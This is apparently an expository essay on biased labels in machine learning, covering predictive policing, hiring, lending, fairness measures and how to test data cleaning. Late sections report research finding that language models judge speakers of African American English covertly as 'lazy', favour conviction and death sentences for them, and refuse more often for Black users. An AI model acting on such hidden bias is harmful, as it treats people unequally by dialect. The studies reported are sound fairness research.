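Police forces seldom have a better label to use. National surveys estimate how much crime goes unrecorded, but usually not for individual neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac (2016) avoided this problem in *To predict and serve?* by studying drug crime in Oakland, because a public health survey asks Americans about their drug use. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used the survey to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid.

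Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, as in the rest of the city. Residents of these areas were mostly poor and non-white. This is why the tested algorithm, published by the company PredPol, would have targeted Black people so much more often than white people.

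One objection is that the survey places drug users at home, while the police may find them elsewhere. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. This only partly answers the objection, since police may also arrest people for possession far from home, but travel seems unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference. A more important limit is that PredPol says it uses neither arrests nor drug offences, so the study doesn't measure the bias of its commercial product. The study is still good evidence that drug records are a bad label.

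### Predictions that create the next records

A bad label can get worse when predictions influence which records the police collect next. Lum and Isaac simulated this by adding 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent officers, then feeding the new records back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in targeted areas rose increasingly above the rate elsewhere.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the process with a model of one officer and two districts. Each day the officer chooses a district at random, with probabilities based on past records, and discovers crime there at its true rate. Suppose district A has 60% of the crime and 60% of the records, so the data start out accurate. The officer goes to A on 60% of days and finds more crime per visit there, so A's expected share of the new records is

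(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 69%

This raises the chance of sending the officer to A, which raises A's share again. The loop can therefore start without biased data. If the districts had equal crime but A started with 60% of the records, about 60% of new records would come from A, so they would never correct the original error.

The loop's strength depends on whether patrols produce records. In a randomised trial in Pittsburgh, officers made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in the temporary hot spots. Patrols like these would add almost nothing to the arrest data. The danger is probably greatest for offences police discover by looking for them, such as drug possession, and smaller for burglaries, which victims report.

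### Victims' reports instead of arrests

Using only victims' reports should break the loop, because they depend less on where officers go. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether this also removes the bias. It used a survey that asked roughly 10,000 people in Bogotá whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had reported it. In the city's 19 urban districts, the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

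The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then kept only the share of crimes that victims in each district would have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on each version of the data. Each day, the model chose the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares with the most predicted crime. The table compares two districts, with the number of reports calculated from the survey's rates.

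| District | Residents who were victims in half a year | Victims who reported it | Reports per 1,000 residents | Predicted hot spots, as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 23 | 20% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 36 | 126% |

Usaquén had more victims per resident but fewer reports, so the model trained on reports missed most of its hot spots. The model trained on all crimes chose about the right number of hot spots in every district. The minimum crime level for a square to count as a hot spot also varied widely. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, a district with little reporting, it was 2.7 times as high as in Kennedy.

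An obvious correction is to divide each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares, because the correction multiplies every square in a district by the same factor. If two squares in a district with a 20% reporting rate have 20 crimes each, and victims happen to report six in one and two in the other, the corrected counts are 30 and 10. Correcting each square separately would require surveys of hundreds of small areas.

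These results come from simulated crime, and the direction of the bias may differ elsewhere. American research that Akpinar and colleagues review doesn't consistently find less reporting in poor neighbourhoods, and one study found the highest reporting rate for assaults in which both people were Black. Local reporting rates are also hard to find. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), on Baltimore, had to assume a single rate for the whole city. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) instead looks for areas whose reports differ from those of similar areas. Police can use this method to decide where to investigate, but it doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

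### Labels made by past decisions

In hiring data, the label is often an employer's earlier decision, so a model trained on it learns to predict whom the employer preferred rather than who would do the job well. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool probably had this fault, though that depends on whether the company's own past choices served as labels.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that a model trained on prejudiced decisions may or may not inherit the prejudice, depending on the label, and can even come to favour the group that was discriminated against. Suppose many applicants have the same résumé but fall into four equally common types, whose probabilities of performing well are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A manager can tell the types apart at interview, but the records don't include his impressions. He hires everyone at 0.4 or above from group A, but only those at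 0.8 from group B. The table shows what a model that knows the résumé and the group would predict.

| Label | Records used | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed well | People he hired | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Was hired | All applicants | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Was hired and performed well | All applicants | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The true average is 0.50 in both groups. In the first row, the model favours B because the manager held B to a higher standard, so only the best people from B entered the data. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In the other two rows, his prejudice is part of the label, so the model reproduces it.

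They found the same pattern in records of police searches in New York. They treated some searches as if they had not happened, to create datasets with different levels of police bias against African Americans. When a model predicted whether a search would find contraband, more police bias led it to place fewer African Americans in the riskier half. When it predicted whether the police would search someone, more bias had the opposite effect.

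Bias reversal requires a decision-maker who sees useful information that the records omit and who holds one group to a different standard. The outcome must also be measured without bias, which isn't the case if the manager who set the higher standard for B also writes the performance reviews. Discrimination that comes from stereotypes, or from judging one group less accurately, may have other effects. The result can also change direction if the model can't use group membership or infer it from other features. The first row's predictions are also wrong for both groups and become more wrong for B as prejudice grows, so a company shouldn't rely on reversal to cancel out past discrimination.

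### Outcomes that nobody observes

Lenders have a similar problem because they learn whether people repay only if they approve the loan. A model's training data therefore contain no repayment outcomes for rejected applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that received 9,780 applications, accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults. Among accepted applicants, 4.2% defaulted. Among all applicants, the rate could be anything from 1.7%, if every rejected person would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have.

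Many lenders guess the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some researchers attribute any benefit from it to chance, while others see moderate improvements.

*Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) reports simulations, run with Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of a lender repeatedly retraining its model. In each of ten rounds, the model approved applicants it predicted would repay, and the lender retrained it after seeing their outcomes. The researchers compared seven strategies for handling rejected applicants, using three datasets and two kinds of model. One strategy ignored these applicants, five assigned them guessed outcomes, and an ideal one, called Oracle, used the true outcomes for everyone.

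In one dataset, 22.0% of all applicants would default. After ten rounds, defaulters made up only 17.1% of the training data when the lender ignored rejected applicants. They made up 26.8% when the lender labelled rejected applicants with the model's own predictions, a method called simple extrapolation. This method distorted the data about as much as ignoring the rejected applicants, but in the other direction.

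In standard tests, simple extrapolation nevertheless had the highest accuracy of the seven strategies in all six combinations of dataset and model, although it added no information about whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Oracle was less accurate than ignoring the rejected applicants, which Scarone attributes to the greater variety of real outcomes. Guessed labels can inflate measured accuracy. Suppose a model is right about 80% of approved applicants, and a fifth of the test records are rejected applicants whose labels are its own predictions. If it reproduces all of those labels, its measured accuracy is 84%, even though it hasn't improved.

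Scarone recommends a measure called Kickout, which needs the true outcomes of rejected applicants:

Kickout = (share of rejected applicants who would default) − (share who would repay)

The score is 1 if every rejection was right and −1 if every rejection was wrong. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* also found a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and the quality of rejections.

One way to get the true outcomes is to randomly approve some of the people the model would reject. Approving 2–5% of them was enough to reveal how distorted the training data had become, with almost no loss. In one experiment, approving all of them lowered accuracy by only 1.5% and raised Kickout by 16%.

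These simulations tracked overall defaults, not discrimination between groups, and measuring discrimination requires larger samples. If a lender approves 2% of 10,000 applicants it would normally reject, it can estimate the default rate of the whole group to within about seven percentage points. If 20 of those 200 approved applicants belong to a minority, the margin for the minority is about 22 points. The lender would have to approve a larger share of the minority applicants it normally rejects to find out whether it had been treating them unfairly.

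### Learning the right rule from wrong labels

Sometimes a developer knows that some labels are wrong but not which ones. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can then make a model more accurate. Their constraint, equal opportunity, requires the model to have the same true-positive rate for each group, as measured on the faulty records.

In the hiring example, suppose half of each group is qualified, but the managers rejected a random half of the qualified people in B. Suppose also that the best possible rule for reading résumés selects half of each group and is wrong about 10% of people. A training program has no data on who is actually qualified, so it compares rules by how often they disagree with the firm's records.

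| Rule | Disagreements in A | Disagreements in B | Total disagreements | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for both groups | 60 | 120 | 180 | 100 |
| Best rule for A, reject all of B | 60 | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| Reject everyone | 300 | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Without a constraint, the program rejects all of B, because most people the best rule selects from B have negative labels. With the constraint, a true-positive rate of zero in B would require a rate of zero in A too, and rejecting everyone disagrees with the records far more often. The best rule meets the constraint because it selects 90% of the people hired from each group (270 of 300 in A and 90 of 100 in B). Random rejections reduced the number of positive labels in B but not the share of them that the best rule selects.

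If r is group B's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate and v is the share of qualified people in B whose label is wrongly negative, the constraint recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2v) − η] > 0

For the firm, r is 0.4 and v is 0.5, so the condition holds if η is below 0.375. The constraint works best when B is small, because A's correct labels then have more influence.

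Reweighting also works in this example. Giving each hired person in B a weight of three makes the hiring rates equal and leads the program to the best rule. But reweighting can fail if group B is also missing records at rates that depend on the true label, while equal opportunity still works under a similar condition. Equalised odds, a stricter constraint that also requires equal false-positive rates, fails even in the simple case. The best rule selects 110 people in B with negative labels, so it appears to make many more false-positive errors in B than in A.

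The theorem assumes that both groups are equally qualified, that the best rule is equally accurate for both, and that the wrong labels are random. The last assumption would fail if managers had turned down everyone in B with a certain degree. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to many other kinds of data, but still requires that the most accurate model be fair on the true data. If the firm's records were correct and only 100 people in B were qualified, the same constraint would lead it to select 200 people from B, 110 of them unqualified. The firm therefore needs outside evidence about its labels before using the constraint.

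### Relabelling, predicting something else or not building

Relabelling is suitable when people can still judge the original evidence. The firm could blindly relabel all 600 rejected applications instead of only a sample. Suppose, as before, that the new assessors pass 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones. In B, they would correct 80 of the 100 wrong labels but wrongly pass 20 unqualified people. In A, they would wrongly pass 30. The total number of wrong labels would fall only from 100 to 70, but the share of B's qualified people with a negative label would drop from half to a tenth. This drop matters because Ceccon and colleagues found that switching even a fifth of a group's positive labels could greatly widen the gap in true-positive rates. Reassessing the applications that the new assessors passed would remove many of the new errors.

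Changing the predicted outcome is better when the labels contain no errors to correct but measure the wrong thing, as with medical costs. This remedy needs a more suitable outcome that is recorded for everyone, or for a representative sample. Hospitals had diagnoses and laboratory tests. A lender can create such a sample by approving some rejected applicants, and an employer can offer some of them a trial. A court that wants to predict crime but has only re-arrests, as in the COMPAS data, has no comparable option.

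If no acceptable label exists and nobody can collect one, the developer should consider not building the system. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, see a warning sign when a trait such as ethnic origin influences nearly everything in the data. They also argue that a more accurate model wouldn't solve many of the ethical problems of predictive policing. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year and Oakland banned it in 2021. But dropping the software doesn't remove the bad label. Lum and Isaac point out that human analysts have often used the same records to decide where to send patrols.

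## Testing whether the change to the data worked

A developer who has deleted records, filtered text or corrected labels still has to find out whether the resulting model discriminates less. The test has six steps:

1. Choose the measure, the groups and the largest acceptable gap before training anything.
2. Set the test data aside before cleaning, and don't clean them.
3. Check whether the test labels have the fault that the cleaning was meant to fix.
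4. Train one model on the original data, one on the cleaned data, and one on the original data minus an equal number of randomly chosen records.
5. Compare the results for each group, and for combinations such as older women.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that determine chance features of training such as the order of the records.

### Measures, test data and labels

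A developer who picks the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the model look fairer. In the first hiring example, the firm's model had a true-positive gap of 30 points but a precision gap of only 15. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research in which one model got very different fairness scores depending on choices about design and evaluation, which means someone could "hack" the measure.

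The plan should also cover each group's own rates, because a gap can close just by the better-off group doing worse. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) compared an existing correction with a version that applies it only to the disadvantaged group. Both versions helped that group about equally. The second version left the advantaged group with higher selection and true-positive rates than the first did, so it scored worse on fairness. A lender might still prefer the second version, but a firm with a fixed number of jobs can't select more people from one group without selecting fewer from another.

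Cleaning the test data can make a model look better than it is, as probably happened with Verma and colleagues' accuracy figures.

Uncleaned test records still have the old labels, though. Suppose the firm's managers rejected 100 of the 200 qualified people in group B. A model that copied the managers exactly would be 100% accurate on the firm's records, with no true-positive gap. A model that selected every qualified person would be only 90% accurate, because it would disagree with the records about 100 of the 1,000 applicants. *ABCFair* (2024) found a similar reversal in a dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased test labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones, where the methods that had seemed to offer the best compromise did worse.

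When no clean labels exist, a developer can look for signs of bias in the available labels. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) study outlines that annotators draw around objects such as skin lesions. They train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and count the pixels where its confident predictions differ from the annotator's labels. More differences in one group suggest that its labels are biased, and the direction of the differences suggests whether the outlines are too large or too small. But a model's confident predictions can also be wrong for a group, so even a small set of independently checked labels is better evidence.

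### The random-deletion control

Deleting records changes a model even if the developer picks them at random. To control for this, *AIM* (2024) compared deleting random records from the COMPAS data with deleting the same number of records with high bias scores. Only deleting the high-scoring records made the model fairer. Without the random deletion, a developer couldn't tell whether the scores had helped or whether any smaller dataset would have done as well.

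For text, the random deletion should match the number of words removed, not just the number of pages. C4's blocklist removed mainly long pages, so randomly deleting the same number of pages would have left the control model with much more text than the filtered model.

### How large a gap can be noise

Suppose a model recognises 40 of the 50 deserving people from group B in the test set, a true-positive rate of 80%. The 95% margin of error is about

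1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11

The rate among all such people could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. A gap is even less certain, because it depends on two uncertain rates. If the test set has 50 deserving people from each group and the model's real rate is 80% for both, the margin for the gap is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.16

Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 490 deserving people from each group. If a quarter of the applicants from B are deserving, the firm needs almost 2,000 applicants from B.

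Testing two models on the same people gives a more precise comparison than testing them on different people, because only the people whose results changed matter. Suppose the old model recognised 35 of 50 people and the new one recognises 40, having gained eight and lost three. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur 23% of the time. The rise from 70% to 80% is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

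With 50 people per group, a real gap of ten percentage points would usually not be statistically significant, so a non-significant gap doesn't show that the change worked. It is safer to require the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie within the limit chosen at the start, which makes the test harder for a developer to pass with a small test set.

Combining attributes makes the groups even smaller. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest group in which a disadvantage can be detected. If a model rejects half of all people, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten to provide significant evidence of disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of all people, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. For smaller groups, the result should be reported as unknown. Testing many combinations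 also produces false alarms. In 20 independent comparisons with no real gaps, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%.

Testers can also compare records that differ only in protected attributes, as Verma and colleagues did. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did this for a neural network trained on the Adult data, using 90 combinations of protected attributes. In the worst cases, changing only these attributes produced about 18 clearly different scores for otherwise identical people. Comparing two versions at a time would have missed how widely the scores varied. This method needs data on few real people, but it leaves proxies for the protected attributes unchanged, so it can't detect a model that marks down graduates of women's colleges.

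### Why one training run is not enough

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed. On new recordings similar to the training data, the runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The run that did best on the familiar kind of recording did worst on Common Voice, so anyone choosing a run by ordinary validation would have picked the wrong one.

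The seed also affected the gaps between groups. On a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points between runs, while the usual confidence interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide. In nine runs that varied both the seed and how much the audio was compressed, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression explained 8%. For gaps by age and gender, compression mattered more. A larger and more varied training set weakened the effect of the seed but didn't remove it.

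A developer could easily mistake an improvement caused by the random seed for one caused by cleaning the data. Ginjala and colleagues estimate that detecting a change of 0.5 in the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups takes about five runs of each version. They base that estimate on only six runs, and other models may need more or fewer, but five per version is a reasonable start.

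A method can give consistent results across seeds and still be wrong. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a correction to an early-warning system's predictions with 20 seeds. Correcting for residency changed 706 predictions in every run, all for the international group. The method treats the smallest group in the dataset as the disadvantaged one, whether or not it is, so running it with more seeds wouldn't reveal that it had chosen the wrong group.

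### Cleaner text, mixed results

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most thorough tests of whether cleaner text produces a less biased model. They cleaned 50 million tokens of news, web pages and Wikipedia in three stages.

They first counted words that refer to each group, such as "he" and "bride", using lists that a language model had proposed and a person had checked. They measured imbalance as

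DR = ½ Σ |share of group i − 1/M|

where M is the number of groups. Words for men made up 71.6% of the gendered words, so DR was 0.216, where 0 means equal shares.

Next, they used language models to find stereotypes and score their strength, then removed the strongest. For gender, they removed 13,452 sentences, about 2.6% of those that mentioned men or women. On 134 test sentences, the filter's results matched human annotators' judgments 80% of the time.

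Finally, they swapped groups in some of the remaining sentences, for example replacing "He is a software developer" with "She is a software developer". A basic version swapped words from a list, while a careful version skipped historical and political sentences and used a language model to choose words and check the result. The table shows how each version changed the text. The last column shows how one person judged 100 sentences, counting a correct decision to leave a sentence unchanged as a success.

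| Attribute and method | Relevant sentences changed | DR before | DR after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, basic | 38% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 40% |
| Gender, careful | 16% | 0.22 | 0.08 | 77% |
| Age, basic | 34% | 0.36 | 0.05 | 23% |
| Age, careful | 2% | 0.36 | 0.33 | 78% |
| Religion, basic | 30% | 0.41 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Religion, careful | 6% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 46% |

The careful method worked well for gender, because a pronoun is often incidental to a sentence. Writers rarely mention age or religion unless it matters, so most swaps of those terms produce nonsense or falsehoods. The basic method's large improvements in DR for age and religion came mostly from bad sentences.

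The researchers then fine-tuned three models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the text they had cleaned for gender. They separately fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of the original text. The table shows the results for the largest model. The first four rows are standard bias tests. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative, so 0.5 is ideal. On the other three, a score closer to zero is better. For the job rows, the models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a …". I converted the published DR scores for these rows into the share of gendered words that were female.

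| Test | Before fine-tuning | Original text | Basic swaps | Careful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| BBQ | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Female words, stereotypically female jobs | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| Female words, stereotypically male jobs | 21% | 20% | 64% | 53% |
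| General ability (HellaSwag) | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned text improved all four of the model's standard scores, but fine-tuning on the original text led to better results on three of the four. Across all three models, the version fine-tuned on carefully cleaned text beat the model before fine-tuning in nine of twelve comparisons, but beat the version fine-tuned on the original text in only four. Fine-tuning on ordinary text changes a model's behaviour by itself, and many earlier studies credited that change to their cleaning because they didn't include a model fine-tuned on the original text as a control. The control also shows that the cleaning didn't cause the loss of general ability, which was slightly larger with the original text.

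The job completions suggest that the standard tests missed a real effect. When the largest model was trained on the original text, its share of female words was 40 points higher for stereotypically female jobs than for stereotypically male ones. Careful swaps cut this difference by 18 points, to 22, and by 17 and 25 points in the two smaller models. The swaps weakened the link between gender and occupation, which the standard tests either don't measure or mix with other things. HONEST, for instance, measures hurtful language.

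The method was also at fault because it only replaced male words with female ones. This made female words more common for every kind of job, including those where the model already used too many. The smallest model used female words 95% of the time for stereotypically female jobs. The fine-tuning text was also tiny compared with the text that first taught the models their stereotypes. The job test favours the method because it measures almost exactly what the cleaning changed. Görge and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds, so small differences, such as 0.121 against 0.124 on HONEST, may be due to chance.

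### No theory to replace the test

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that researchers can't yet predict which change to training data would produce a model with a chosen behaviour, so fairness work remains trial and error. Their example is an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as official US statistics record them. Giving the training images the same proportions isn't enough, and they know of no training method that achieves the goal.

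Their claim is a little too sweeping if it includes rough predictions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' experiments, for example, give a developer reason to expect that balanced images late in training will reduce a general preference for men. They don't show how large the reduction will be in a new model, or what else will change. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers can already forecast a model's overall loss from smaller training runs, and hope for similar forecasts of bias. Until those forecasts exist, a developer has to train the model and measure the result.

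### A test that passes wrongly

A well-run test can still miss discrimination if it measures the wrong thing. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, examined twelve language models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only favourable descriptions, such as "brilliant". The researchers then showed the models tweets in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what the writers were like. The same two models associated African American English with words such as "lazy".

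The difference affected hypothetical decisions. Given only a defendant's words, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Some of the tweets were paired to have the same meaning in both dialects, and tests with other dialects and with garbled text suggested that the models weren't simply reacting to non-standard English.

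Training on human feedback improved only what the models said openly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the overt descriptions rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while the average for the covert descriptions stayed at about −1. A developer who tested the models only with direct questions would have concluded that the training had worked. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter and train against open racism because they recognise it, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

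The problem persisted in later models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate paired tweets for twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026). All three rated African American English less favourably. The differences were mostly small or moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time, but grew when they saw both together, as they might when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. Naming the dialects often made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that models were more favourable when race was explicit. All three models date from 2024, so the strongest current ones may behave differently.

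Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to give both tweets in a pair the same scores. This reduced the difference for half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the difference grew for eight of the twelve when the model compared them side by side. A firm that ranks applicants against each other therefore needs to test the model on side-by-side comparisons.

A test should also count refusals. Many audits drop them, according to *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026). In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, refused more requests when users said they were Black. When the request was in African American English instead, the models almost never refused, but their answers were more negative about sensitive topics. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with a language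 model's help, so real speakers might get different results. Still, a tester who only stated the user's race, or who ignored refusals, would have missed much of this.

### After release

A test result applies only to the model version and population tested. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data undid a model's safety training, and other work suggesting that bias from pretraining survives later fine-tuning. A company that adapts a cleaned model to its own documents could therefore bring back the original problem without adding any biased examples. It should repeat the test after every fine-tune and every update from a supplier.

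The speech-recognition runs showed that a system also needs a new test when it is used on a new population. For example, a firm that starts hiring in another country should collect a test set there before relying on its old results.

Between tests, the firm should monitor:

- Each group's selection rate, which is available immediately.
- The mix of applicants, since a change in who applies can alter the rates even if the model stays the same.
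- Later outcomes, including those of some people the model would have rejected, because simulations of retrained credit models showed how misleading the approved cases alone can be.
- Refusals, complaints, and decisions that staff overrule, by group where the firm can lawfully record it.

Monthly figures are noisy. If a model selects 50% of 600 applicants from group A and 40% of 400 from group B in one month, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about six points. Three months of such data reduce it to under four. The firm should decide in advance how large a change would make it investigate or suspend the model, and keep the previous version so it can switch back if necessary.

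## When the data are accurate and the world is unequal

Cleaning can't improve records that contain no errors. In the second of the two histories behind the hiring firm's table, the managers judged everyone correctly. Of the 600 applicants from group A, 300 were qualified, as were 100 of the 400 from group B. Suppose the firm has confirmed this with outside evidence, such as a blind reassessment of old applications. Balancing would make the records less accurate, so the firm needs a reason other than accuracy to do it, and it needs to know what it would lose by balancing.

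### The price of equal rates

Suppose the firm has 400 jobs and can tell exactly who is qualified. If it hires every qualified applicant, it takes 50% of A and 25% of B. If the labels were wrong, hiring 40% of each group would treat qualified people in both groups alike. With accurate labels, it means rejecting 60 qualified people from A and hiring 60 unqualified people from B. Everyone hired from A can then do the job, but only 100 of the 160 hired from B can, and colleagues may come to expect less of anyone from B.

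The firm could also close only part of the gap. Moving one job from A to B narrows it by 1/600 + 1/400, or about 0.42 percentage points, so each point of narrowing means 2.4 fewer qualified hires. Cutting the gap from 25 points to 15 would mean 24 fewer.

Real employers can't identify qualified people perfectly, so the first few times they hire someone from B instead of A, they lose fewer qualified hires than an employer who could. With a single cutoff, the last person hired from A and the best person rejected from B have nearly the same score. If their chances of being qualified are 55% and 50%, the firm can make 20 such swaps and lose only one qualified hire on average. The average loss per swap rises as the firm moves further down B's ranking.

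### Measures that conflict

The firm might give up on equal hiring rates and ask only that its model make mistakes equally often in both groups. Even this is usually impossible. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a formula that links the relevant measures:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, PPV is precision, FNR is the share of qualified people the model misses, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of unqualified people it selects. Together, p and FNR determine how many qualified people the model finds, and PPV then determines how many unqualified people it selects.

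Suppose the firm's model has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 300 | 100 |
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 80 |
| Unqualified | 300 | 300 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 20 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

An unqualified member of A is three times as likely to get a job as an unqualified member of B. The firm could raise B's false-positive rate to 20% by selecting 40 more unqualified people from B, but its precision for B would fall to 57%, because only 80 of the 140 people selected from B would be qualified.

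Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a cutoff. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% really have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
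- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have it get the same average score in both groups.

A short calculation shows the conflict. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

For group A, with p = 0.5, this gives x = 1 − y. For group B, with p = 0.25, it gives x = (1 − y)/3. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, meaning the model predicts perfectly. Without perfect prediction, the conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that satisfying the conditions even approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

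There are good reasons to want each condition. If scores aren't calibrated, a manager who knows this has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. If scores aren't balanced, unqualified people in one group get higher scores than unqualified people in the other, without having done anything to earn the difference.

The theorem applies to any way of producing scores, including human judgement, so deleting or reweighting records cannot avoid the conflict, but better information about individuals reduces it. If the firm's model had a precision of 95% and a miss rate of 5% in both groups, the false-positive rates would be 5% and 1.7%, a gap of about three percentage points instead of thirteen.

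### What ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about

The best-known case of this conflict is ProPublica's audit of the COMPAS score, which covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) found that the score was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but in different ways. The score falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and it more often gave a low-risk rating to white defendants who went on to reoffend than to Black defendants who did.

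Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, disputed the analysis. As Chouldechova explains, the company showed that a high-risk rating was about equally precise for both groups. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica, found that the score was calibrated. The two sides measured different things, so both sets of figures could be right.

In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. If precision and miss rates had been equal, her formula implies that the false-positive rate for Black defendants would have been

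(0.51 ÷ 0.49) ÷ (0.39 ÷ 0.61) ≈ 1.6

times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, because the score also missed more of the white defendants who reoffended. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 on the ten-point scale was too low and preferred 7, but the imbalance persisted there too.

COMPAS is an imperfect example of an unequal world, because arrests are a doubtful record of crime. If 60% of each group reoffended, and police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the re-arrest rates would be 51% and 39%, as in the data. ProPublica's processing error, which kept too many re-arrested people in the dataset, probably inflated both rates. Anyone predicting re-arrest still faces the conflict between fairness measures, but policing might account for some or all of the difference in base rates.

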